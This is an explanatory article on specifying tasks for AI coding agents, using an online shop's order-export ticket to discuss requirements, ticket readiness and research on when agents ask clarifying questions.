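# Task specification for AI coding assistants: turning vague tickets into checkable requirements

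## Tickets, requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria

A task for an AI coding assistant usually begins as a *ticket*, also called an issue, which is a feature request or bug report as its author first wrote it. Task specification is the work of turning that ticket into a *specification*, a written account of what the software must do and within what limits. The specification must be exact enough that a coding agent can write the code and that people or tests can check the finished program against it. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads a code repository (the store of a program's files and their history), edits files and runs commands to carry out a task given in words.

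Few tickets come near that standard. Suppose the support staff of an online shop pass this one to its developers:

> Customers want to download their orders. Can we add an export?

Nobody could check a finished program against those two sentences. A PDF of the last ten orders would satisfy them, and so would a spreadsheet of every order since the shop opened. Someone also has to choose a time zone for the dates, because a purchase at 23:30 on 31 December in New York falls at 04:30 on 1 January in UTC, which is in a different year. The ticket describes an *underspecified task*, one whose description fits several materially different programs, not all of them wanted.

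### What the agent does with a ticket

Besides reading the ticket, the agent can search the repository, where many teams keep files of standing instructions. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes these files, which apply to every session in a codebase, from specifications, which matter only to tasks that create or change a particular piece of functionality.

The agent then works in a loop. The language model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a file search or a test runner, observes the result and plans again. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) traces this loop to a framework named ReAct. Given the export ticket, the agent would find the code that lists a customer's orders, write a function that turns them into a file, add a button, run the existing tests, fix any failures and submit the changes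 for review. The loop works well on mistakes that produce an error message, but a wrong guess about time zones doesn't produce one. The code runs and the tests pass, even though the file is wrong for a few customers every New Year.

A developer writing the export by hand would notice that the date comparison needs a time zone, and might ask which one to use. Breaux and Singhal argue that software teams have long relied on developers to discover unstated needs while coding and fill them in, often without writing anything down. When an agent writes the code, the developer no longer encounters these gaps. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on when agents should ask questions, warns that the agent may silently adopt one plausible interpretation. Later work then builds on that choice, so correcting it takes more work.

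*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back against what an agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the 16,118 episodes kept, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. In one such case, involving pagination, the agent built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted page-by-page navigation. These figures are rough because the language model that labelled the causes matched human experts 72% of the time, and the logs do not show developers who quietly fixed the code themselves.

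Training may be one reason models rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on general-knowledge questions. Most models identified a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered, and even those most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that human raters find helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. They did not test that explanation, and the models they used (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and others) are now old.

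Newer agents ask questions when their instructions require it, which helps but does not guarantee working code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs whose opening requests lacked critical requirements, and had each agent question a simulated client before writing any code. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all the acceptance tests on 67 of the tasks.

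### From the ticket to a requirement

After asking around, the shop's developers can replace the request with statements like the one on the right. A CSV file is a plain-text table with commas between the values.

| Raw ticket | One finished requirement |
|---|---|
| Customers want to download their orders. Can we add an export? | When a customer requests an export for a range of at most 366 days, the shop shall return a CSV file with one row for each of that customer's orders in the range, counting dates in UTC and including both end dates, under the columns order id, date, status and total. |

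The requirement is longer because it records decisions to use UTC, include the last day, and set a limit that allows a whole leap year. The agent no longer has to make those choices, and a reviewer can check whether the code follows them. Other decisions, such as how refunds appear, go into separate requirements.

A handful of terms recur in any discussion of specifications:

| Term | Meaning | In the orders export |
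|---|---|---|
| Requirement | One statement in a specification of something the software must do or a property it must have | A refund appears with a negative total. |
| Constraint | A limit on the solution or on the agent's work, such as a response time, a permitted library or the files it may change | The file format is CSV. |
| Invariant | A property that must hold before and after the change | Customers can see only their own orders. |
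| Precondition | What must be true before an operation runs | The start date is no later than the end date, and the range covers at most 366 days. |
| Postcondition | What must be true when the operation ends | The file has a header line and exactly one row for each matching order. |
| Acceptance criterion | An observable condition that decides whether the software meets a requirement | For a range without orders, the download contains the header line and nothing else. |
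| Test oracle | Whatever decides if the output of a test is right | A developer writes out the correct file for three known orders, and the test compares the download with it. |
| Regression | Behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it | The order history page stops loading once the export is in place. |

Requirements and acceptance criteria are the two terms people most often confuse. A requirement covers every case, including every date range a customer might pick. An acceptance criterion names something a person or a test can observe, and a requirement may need several. A test also needs an oracle, a way to determine the correct output, because running the code shows only the actual output. If the agent creates the expected file by running its own export, the comparison will pass even if the export is wrong.

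### Specification before AI

The habit of stating what a program must achieve apart from how it does so is much older than coding agents. In October 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for it, drawing on earlier work by Robert Floyd:

P {Q} R

If the precondition P is true before program Q starts, then R, the description of the result, is true when Q finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q for as long as y ≤ r. For non-negative whole numbers, the claim is

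true {Q} (r < y and x = r + y × q)

With x = 17 and y = 5, the program stops at q = 3 and r = 2, and 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The word "true" at the start of the formula means that the program has no precondition. If y is 0, however, the subtraction never ends. Hoare's formula is still correct, because the notation only describes the result if the program finishes, a limit that Hoare pointed out. The formula is an early example of a correct specification that leaves out something its users would care about.

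Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned these conditions into a working method for programmers, modelled on commercial contracts. For example, a client in Paris must give a courier a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. In software, the code that calls a routine must satisfy the precondition, and the routine must then deliver the postcondition. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller; if the postcondition fails, it is in the routine. Meyer also insisted that only one side check each condition. The contract for the export would therefore specify whether the calling code must refuse a range of 400 days or the export function must deal with it.

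Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule forbids demands on the client beyond those in the contract, except for general laws and common business practice, which both sides know without writing them out each time. This exception causes trouble with a coding agent because, unlike a longtime colleague, the agent can follow only the unwritten team customs that it can find or guess.

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), comes from the more administrative tradition of large engineering projects. It defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. Constraints can limit the process of building a system as well as the system itself, so a rule about which files an agent may edit qualifies. The standard distinguishes requirements verification, which confirms that the requirements are well formed, from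 requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system the stakeholders want. An export specification could pass verification but fail validation if the customers who asked for a download turn out to need invoices for their tax returns. The 2018 text is the second edition, and ISO's *Systems and software engineering* project page lists a committee draft of a third.

Much commercial software instead adopted Agile methods, which, as Breaux and Singhal recount, cut written requirements down to short user stories from the late 1990s and relied on skilled developers to work out the rest. The precise requirements that remained were mostly in tests. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test before the code that must pass it. Behaviour-driven development words the tests so that non-programmers can read them, as scenarios of the form *Given* a situation, *When* something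 happens, *Then* a result follows. The empty-range criterion would read: given a customer with no orders in March, when the customer exports March, then the file contains only the header line. Tools can run such scenarios as automated tests, which is why *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, treats both methods as forerunners of today's practice.

In that practice, *spec-driven development*, a written specification precedes and guides the agent's code. The term became a buzzword in 2025, when several tools for it also appeared. One motive, according to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), is that intent stated only in a chat session gets lost. The term has never been precise, and by October 2025 Böckeler was already hearing people use "spec" to mean any detailed prompt.

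### When the reader is a machine

Developers used to consult a specification, interpret it and write the code themselves. Breaux and Singhal describe a specification for a coding agent as an operational input, meaning that the agent works directly from the text. A vague sentence that a human reader would once have questioned or ignored can now become running code within minutes.

Generating code from specifications predates language models. Böckeler worked on projects in model-driven development, where people described a system in a formal diagram or a structured language and a purpose-built generator turned the description into code. The approach never took off for business applications because it brought too much overhead and too many restrictions. Language models remove much of that burden, since they accept ordinary prose and need no custom generator. But ordinary prose loses a benefit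 of structured languages, which let tools warn an author that a specification is invalid, incomplete or inconsistent. No parser rejects a ticket that says "Can we add an export?", and an agent will produce a program from it.

The output also varies. Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification and got different results, then added more and more detail to make them more similar. Detail did not guarantee that the agent would follow instructions either. In another trial, the agent mistook notes describing existing classes (units of code) for a new specification and created duplicates.

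An example from Piskala shows how hard it is to write a complete specification in plain language. The vague request is "Add photo sharing to my app." The improved version specifies the file types, a 10-megabyte limit, the storage location, the resizing rule and who may delete a photo, and Piskala considers it enough for the AI to produce what the developer intended. But it omits who may see the photos, the first thing a user of a sharing feature would want to know, so an agent would have to decide that alone.

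### Three roles for a specification

Teams also differ in what they do with a specification once the code exists. Böckeler distinguishes three roles, and Piskala defines them more fully.

In *spec-first* work, the team writes the specification and the agent builds from it, but the document may then go out of date or be discarded. The agent would make fewer wrong guesses about the shop's export, but a developer who wanted to know a year later whether negative totals were deliberate would have to work it out from the code. Every approach Böckeler examined was at least spec-first, and many had no clear plan for maintaining the specification afterwards.

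A *spec-anchored* team keeps the specification alongside the code and changes both together. If the shop adds a column to the export, it also amends the requirement, and tests derived from the specification fail when the code doesn't match it. Piskala recommends this arrangement for most production systems, though this is a practitioner's judgement. It takes extra work, because somebody must update the specification whenever the behaviour changes.

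Under *spec-as-source*, people edit only the specification and a tool generates all the code. Car makers already do this for some of their code. Engineers design control algorithms in the modelling program Simulink, test them there, and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. Piskala argues that regeneration prevents specification and code from drifting apart. This argument is strong for a conventional generator with fixed translation rules but weaker for a language model, given the variation Böckeler saw between runs. The export's requirements do not specify the row order, so one run might produce code that lists the newest orders first and the next run code that lists the oldest first, and both would match the specification. A customer whose spreadsheet relied on the previous row order would call the change a regression.

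## Judging whether a ticket is ready for a coding agent

Before an agent starts on a ticket, somebody has to read it and decide whether to hand it over as it is, specify it further, split it or keep it for a person. It helps to take the options in this order:

1. If a mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed, or if working out what to build is most of the job, a person keeps the ticket.
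2. If the ticket asks for several changes that people could test separately, the team splits it.
3. If the ticket and the existing code leave open a choice that users would notice, someone makes that choice and writes it down.
4. Any other ticket goes to the agent unchanged.

A spelling mistake on the checkout page goes straight to the agent, but a person handles a fault in the login system, however well the ticket describes it.

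GitHub, which sells a coding agent called Copilot, gives its customers similar advice. It suggests that developers consider doing some tasks themselves, including production-critical problems, work involving security or personal information, ambiguous tasks, and tasks they want to learn from. For ambiguous tasks, though, Copilot can also research the repository and draft a plan before it changes any code. The draft may reveal undecided questions while they are still easy to settle.

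GitHub suggests splitting a request to rewrite three million lines of Java in Go into separate tickets for parts such as the authentication module, each with its own check. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* also lists fixed limits for Copilot. A session can change only one repository and open only one *pull request* (a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the project), and it stops after 59 minutes. If the shop kept its website and its order-handling code in separate repositories, an export that required changes to both would need two tickets.

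### Bug reports and feature requests

A bug report mostly needs evidence of what happened and steps to reproduce it. If the order history page lists every March order twice, the correct behaviour is obvious, and the agent can repeat the steps after its fix to confirm that the duplicates are gone. A feature request, such as one for a data export, mostly needs decisions, because nobody can judge whether the export is correct until someone decides what it should contain.

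Much of the research on coding agents concerns bugs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of these agents, consists of 500 real tickets. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) classified 441 of them as bug reports and 41 as feature requests. They labelled the kinds of information in each bug report, then ran an agent on it nine times, three with each of three language models. The odds of a correct fix were three to four times as high when the reporter had suggested a fix. Including steps to reproduce the bug had no statistically clear association with success, although developers in surveys rank these steps among the most valuable parts of a report.

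Bruno and colleagues then took 65 reports that contained every main kind of information and deleted one kind at a time, changing the text but not the bug. Deleting the reproduction steps and the expected behaviour made no significant difference. Deleting the suggested fixes cut the odds of success by about a third, and deleting both the fixes and the pointers to the faulty code cut them by more than half.

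Reporters should still include reproduction steps, because these 65 reports were unusually complete and other details could make up for whatever was missing. A reporter who can suggest the right fix has also done much of the agent's work. Deleting a suggested fix hurt the agent's results when it described the complete solution, but made no difference when it described only part of one. Few customers could write a complete solution, but a developer who looks at the code before assigning the ticket sometimes can.

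### What goes with a merged pull request

In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) studied both kinds of ticket in real projects, using 3,180 pull requests that Copilot had opened in response to GitHub issues. Sayagh drew up 32 criteria, partly from GitHub's advice, and had the language model GPT-5-mini score every issue on each of them from 0 (missing) to 5 (excellent). The model read the title, the description and any comments posted before Copilot opened its pull request. It scored each issue three times, and Sayagh used the majority score.

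Agreement between the three runs was strong on 23 criteria, moderate on six and poor on three. It was lowest on whether an issue flags a sensitive task, which depends on project knowledge that the model lacked. To check accuracy, Sayagh sorted ten issues for each criterion without seeing the model's ratings, which were good or excellent for half of them. Sayagh's judgement matched the model's in 83% of cases. Sayagh then sorted the issues again for the criteria with the most mismatches, and agreement rose to 89%. The 83% figure is safer, because rechecking only the worst disagreements tends to raise agreement by chance alone.

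Sayagh compared the merge rate of issues that scored 4 or 5 on a criterion with that of issues that scored lower:

| Quality of the issue | Difference in merge rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Contains all the information needed to act on it | +16.7 |
| Is small enough for one automated change | +16.4 |
| Asks for a common kind of task | +13.1 |
| Covers expected behaviour and edge cases | +10.7 |
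| Avoids ambiguity | +8.4 |
| Identifies the relevant files or modules | +6.4 |
| Suggests an approach | +6.1 |
| Describes the outside services and libraries involved | −6.9 |
| Specifies configuration and versions | −9.4 |
| Gives steps to reproduce the problem | −11.5 |

Developers merged 77% of the pull requests from issues that scored high on every favourable criterion, compared with 46% from issues that scored low on all of them. Shorter issues also had higher merge rates.

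Sayagh also trained a model to predict from the issue and the project's history whether developers would merge the pull request. The model had a 72% chance of ranking a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen rejected one (its AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. A version without the 32 criteria for issue quality reached 68.8% using only the length of the text, the number of comments and commenters, and the project's record of pull requests, so the criteria added about three points.

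### Why rewriting a ticket might not help

These associations do not show that rewriting a ticket would get its pull request merged. Many short issues are short because the job is easy. A long account of library versions may indicate a hard job, and deleting it would not make the job easier. Telling an agent how to trigger a bug is unlikely to make its work worse, so the result for reproduction steps may instead reflect people writing more detailed steps for bugs that are hard to fix.

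Merging is also a poor measure of whether the agent did what the ticket asked. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 agent pull requests that projects had turned down or abandoned. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them, another 23% duplicated other work, and an incorrect implementation was the main reason in only 3%. Merged changes can also be wrong. An export that used the wrong time zone would still be a success in Sayagh's data if a reviewer merged it.

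A proper test would improve a random half of a pool of tickets and compare the resulting code. Bruno and colleagues deleted information from good reports, which is closer to such a test than merge rates are, but they did not add information to poor ones.

Until someone runs that test, the merge figures offer modest support for GitHub's current advice. GitHub asks for a clear description, complete acceptance criteria and directions about which files to change, though it says Copilot can often find the files itself. Sayagh's results also support this advice, with a smaller difference for naming files than for limiting the scope. The data fit less well with GitHub's suggestions for which tasks to try first, which include fixing bugs, improving test coverage and updating documentation. According to Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes but only 42% of its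 bug fixes and 37% of its test changes, though today's models are stronger than the ones studied.

GitHub also recommends writing each issue for someone new to the codebase and including an example of the desired result. Its sample rewrite narrows a request to convert a whole repository to a newer coding pattern to just one component, and adds a few lines of code showing the pattern and a request for tests. That component handles authentication, which GitHub elsewhere lists among the tasks developers may want to do themselves.

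### How experts judged the SWE-bench tickets

Judging whether a ticket is clear is harder than it looks, even for experienced developers. The original SWE-bench gave an agent a real GitHub issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then ran tests the agent had not seen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks. Three of them rated each issue from 0 (well specified) to 3, and a rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. They flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified. This is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and the reviewers were not always experts in the code.

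In one of the tickets, the reporter said that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it. They asked whether they had missed something. An agent could reasonably have made the setting work, removed it or left it alone. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, in exact words that the project's developers chose after the report.

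The reviewers also found unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for various faults and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

Even this selection contained many faulty tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% (*SWE-bench Verified*), but the true rate appears to be higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, so at least about 16% of the benchmark is flawed. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce fixes seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later estimated that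 about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

Memorized fixes also make the results of Bruno and colleagues harder to interpret, because their bug reports came from SWE-bench Verified. One of the models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was among those that OpenAI found reproducing fixes from memory. Deleting the pointers to the faulty code had no measurable effect on that model's success. It may have found the code without help or memorized the fix.

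When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it gave its investigating agents access to each repository so that they could separate ambiguity that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could infer. This distinction is useful for any ticket. If all the shop's existing reports count dates in UTC, an agent can discover that convention, but it can't discover from the code which columns customers want in their files.

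### Scoring the orders export

The checklist below combines GitHub's advice with the criteria that did well in Sayagh's study. Its 0-to-2 scale follows a scorecard in Bertram's practitioner's guide, *Copilot Agent Mode vs. Cloud Agent* (2026). The scores help organise a careful reading of the ticket but do not predict the chance of success.

| Question | Export ticket | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would a mistake be easy to notice and cheap to undo? | 1 | The export alters no orders, but a fault could show one customer another's purchases. |
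| Is it a single change that one person can review? | 2 | It adds one download to one part of the shop. |
| Do the ticket and the code settle every choice that users would notice? | 0 | The file format, date range, columns and treatment of refunds are all open. |
| Could a reviewer tell from the ticket when the work is finished? | 0 | It has no acceptance criteria. |
| Can the agent find the relevant code? | 1 | The ticket names no files, but a search for the order history page should lead there. |
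| Can the agent do the work without outside services or special configuration? | 2 | The shop already stores the orders. |

The export ticket's total of 6 out of 12 matters less than its two zeros. It scored zero for open choices and acceptance criteria, so it needs further specification. A zero for the risk of a mistake would mean giving the ticket to a person, and a zero for size would mean splitting it.

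Both scores of 0 rise to 2 once the ticket records the shop's decisions on the format, dates, columns, empty ranges and refunds. The risk score stays at 1, so a person should check who can download which orders, whether a person or an agent writes the code. A team can catch such gaps earlier by adding some of these questions to its form for new tickets. GitHub suggests fields for the description and the acceptance criteria.

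### When specifying pays

Settling these choices takes time, and sometimes it is cheaper to let the agent guess and then correct the result. Suppose the agent's work fails with probability p if the ticket stays as it is and with probability q after further specification. If each failure costs R hours of rework, the expected rework is pR hours without the specification and qR hours with it. Specifying therefore pays when its cost, C, meets this condition:

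C < (p − q) × R

For example, if specifying the export lowers the probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.4 and a failure wastes three hours, the break-even point is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. A developer who can settle the open choices in 20 minutes should do so, but an afternoon of meetings would take more time than it saved. These numbers, like the other values of R below, are illustrative.

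How long rework takes depends heavily on how soon someone notices the failure. If the agent produces a PDF when the shop wanted a CSV file, the first person to open it will see the mistake, and fixing it might take half an hour. The same fall in risk would then justify only six minutes of specifying. A wrong time zone might go unnoticed until customers complained in January, and a developer would then have to trace the error, correct the code and help customers replace their files. If that took 20 hours, up to four hours of specifying would be worthwhile. When time is short, it is best to settle first the choices where a wrong guess would be hard to notice.

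A cheaper agent saves money on rework, but people still have to review each attempt. Bertram cites a Harvard study of 718 firms in which agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, while the average time to review one rose by 49%. A developer should write the code by hand if that would take less time than specifying the change, reviewing it and allowing for rework.

The hardest number to estimate is how much a specification lowers the probability of failure. The gap of 31 percentage points between Sayagh's best and worst issues would justify spending up to 56 minutes on a specification if a failure takes three hours to rework, but part of that gap probably exists because the best issues described easier tasks. A team could measure the reduction itself by recording which tickets it specified, which results were wrong and how long the repairs took. It would have to choose the tickets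 to specify at random, because developers might otherwise specify mainly the hard ones, which would make specifications look less useful than they are.

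## Finding missing information and asking for it

The orders-export ticket scored zero for open choices, so someone has to find those choices and settle them before an agent writes any code. When the developer or the agent detects a gap, they search the repository, ask a person about whatever it doesn't settle, and write down the answer. If nobody can answer in time, they record an explicit assumption instead. They search first because searching takes a little computing time, while a question interrupts somebody.

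A single vague word can leave a requirement unclear. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking.

### Comparing several programs

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that models often wrote mutually incompatible programs from identical wording when tested on 1,304 programming tasks, each reworded in four ambiguous ways. In one case, the phrase "filtered by" alone caused this. A script can check for ambiguity by having the model write several programs from one request, running them all on the same inputs, and treating differences in the output as a sign that the request has more than one reading.

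Suppose a model writes ten versions of the orders export, and the script runs each for a test customer who placed an order on the last day of the requested range. Six of the files contain that order and four leave it out. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) calls each group of programs with identical behaviour a semantic cluster and measures the spread across clusters as semantic entropy:

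H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the programs in cluster i. For the export,

H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all ten programs agreed and 1 bit if they split five to five, so the model's choice about the last day is close to a coin toss.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built on this principle. If entropy is above zero, the system treats the requirement as ambiguous and has the model write questions. It then adds the answers to the requirement and generates the final program from the expanded version.

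That threshold is too sensitive, because programs also disagree when one of them has a bug. *CONTRA* reports that when ClarifyGPT's method was rerun with four recent models, only 17% of its questions matched one that the benchmark's makers considered necessary. CONTRA's own method starts from a candidate question, such as whether the last day counts, and drops it if the requirement already contains the answer. The model then writes three programs that assume yes and three that assume no, and runs all six on at least seven inputs. To prevent a single faulty program from deciding the result, the method keeps the question only if, for some input, at least two of the three programs on each side agree and the two sides give different outputs.

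With this method, 45% of the questions the models asked were necessary, and they asked 38% of the necessary questions, up from 28%. The final code hardly improved. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the programs passed their tests, compared with 64.0% after ClarifyGPT's questions and 62.5% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. The tasks were short programming exercises, so a larger project might benefit more from better questions.

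Agreement between programs proves even less than disagreement does, because all ten versions of the export come from one model and share its tendencies. If they all write refunds as positive amounts, the entropy is zero and the shop still gets the wrong file. The result also depends on the inputs. Without an order on the last day, the ten programs would have produced identical files. A small sample can also miss a rarer reading. A model that includes the last day 90% of the time will do so in all ten programs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

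### Comparing formal readings

The same comparison works on requirements before any program exists. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each requirement into a logical formula five times. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looked for a situation that one translation allowed and another ruled out. They tested 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure, and the method flagged 12.

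Several of the disagreements were about boundaries, like the last day of the export. One requirement set a limit on air bubbles for flows of 0 to 200 millilitres per minute, and the next set a different limit for 200 to 400. The translations differed on which limit applies at exactly 200. Another requirement called for a fluid temperature between 33 and 40°C but didn't specify whether 33 and 40 were acceptable. An advantage of a solver over test runs is that it finds the boundary value without anyone having to think of it.

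The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until five fresh translations of each one agreed. This made them unambiguous to the model, but not necessarily correct. One original requirement was that a pump deliver an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version requires exactly the set rate and omits the option of a set volume. Hall and Eiers have a person review the rewritten text, and they acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the formulas matched the original intent.

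### Searching the repository before asking

Only some agents look for answers in the code before they ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that six models asked about vague bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to explore the code first and asked four questions per report on average. It gained almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, which started asking immediately and needed six. DeepSeek-V2 also asked immediately, and one of its questions was what a piece of code was for, which it could have found out by reading the code.

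Code shows what the software does, not what anyone intended. If the shop's old sales report leaves out the last day of a range, that may be a decision or an unreported bug. Two parts of the shop's code may also follow different conventions. A developer can reasonably adopt a convention that appears throughout the code and in its tests, but it is better to ask about one that appears in only one place: "The sales report leaves out the last day. Should the export do the same?"

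### Whether agents ask, and what they do with the answers

To measure how much asking questions helps, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each of the 500 tickets in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the details needed for a fix. Each model worked from the full ticket, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to ask questions. GPT-4o played the person who reported the problem. It had access to the full ticket and the names of the files to change, and it had to say so when it didn't have an answer.

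Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full tickets, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. In these runs, the instructions required the models to ask questions. A separate test gave the models either a full ticket or a summary and let them choose whether to ask. Neutral instructions said they could ask if anything was unclear, and strong ones said success depended on having all the details.

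| Model | Summaries it asked nothing about, neutral instructions | Summaries it asked nothing about, strong instructions | Full tickets it asked about anyway, strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

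In a test of six models under strong instructions, Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen never asked. Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished complete tickets from incomplete ones with much accuracy. Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time under strong instructions, and Sonnet 3.5 was right 84% of the time under moderate ones. All six models are now old, but the results show why a team should test its own "ask if unclear" instruction before relying on it.

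Asking questions also helps newer models a great deal. In the SWE-Clar tests on freelance jobs, Li and colleagues found that questions raised the share of completed tasks from 6% to 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 5% to 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash. With the complete requirements from the start, the two models completed 75% and 71%, so asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between vague and complete requests. Across nine models, agents later misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. An agent that restates each answer in its own words gives the client a chance to catch such mistakes.

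### Which details matter most

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing details do the most harm. They began with 112 SWE-bench tickets that OpenAI's reviewers had rated as badly underspecified, and sorted the reviewers' explanations into six kinds of missing information:

| Kind of information | What it tells the agent | Tickets lacking it |
|---|---|---|
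| Error information | What exactly goes wrong | 65% or 33% |
| Expected behaviour | What should happen instead | 33% or 65% |
| Implementation details | What approach or limits the fix should follow | 37% |
| External references | What an outside document or library says | 15% |
| Reproduction steps | How to trigger the problem | 12% |
| Version and environment | Which versions and settings are involved | 3% |

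The first two rows give alternative figures because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of the tickets and expected behaviour from 33%, but the two figures are swapped in the text.

They then had GPT-5 rewrite the 500 tickets of SWE-bench Verified, three times each, leaving out randomly chosen kinds of information. On a sample of 700 rewritten tickets, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

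To find out which kinds of information mattered most, they trained a model to predict success from the kinds present and calculated a Shapley value for each, which is the average change in the prediction when that kind is added, across every possible order of adding them. Error information had the largest average effect (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036). The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is only tentative, but it makes sense for bugs because an error message often includes the faulty file and line. The ranking also fits the results of Bruno and colleagues, whose agents did worst without suggested fixes and pointers to the code.

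The ranking is a poor guide for tickets that request new features. The export ticket, for example, has no error message to supply, and most of the information it lacks is about expected behaviour.

### Questions that people can answer

A question about an important detail achieves nothing if the person can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 of the rewritten tickets. They counted a question as answerable if the original ticket contained the answer and the rewritten one did not. Answerable questions tended to have four traits, though the differences were modest:

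| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence that the person has | Share the stack trace (the list of calls that led to the error) | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Asks for a precise value | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Asks for something small | Provide a 10-line script that shows the problem | Describe your entire architecture |
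| Asks for something the person can do or see | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a coding agent. Its training rewarded questions that were answerable, specific to the ticket, not already answered there, and about the kinds of information with the largest effects. On 250 tickets, it did as well as GPT-5 with far fewer questions:

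| Who asked the questions | Questions per ticket | Tickets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full ticket | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three tickets, effectively a tie. A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions solved only 24.4% of tickets, little more than the agent solved without any questions.

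One ticket was about stray spaces in PDF files. One of GPT-5's questions was whether an intermediate file contained explicit spaces or "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program. CLARITI generated requests for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions.

### Building a whole program from one sentence

Questions matter even more when there is no existing code to consult. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The average request was about ten words long, while the full document behind it contained 193 requirements. A model could question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds before writing a requirements document. The document scored 1 for each requirement it covered, 0 for each it omitted and −1 for each it contradicted.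 The average score per requirement was 0.21 without questions and 0.49 with them.

Chen and colleagues then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, build the software from three different starting points:

| Type of software | Original request | Document written without questions | Document written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
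| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

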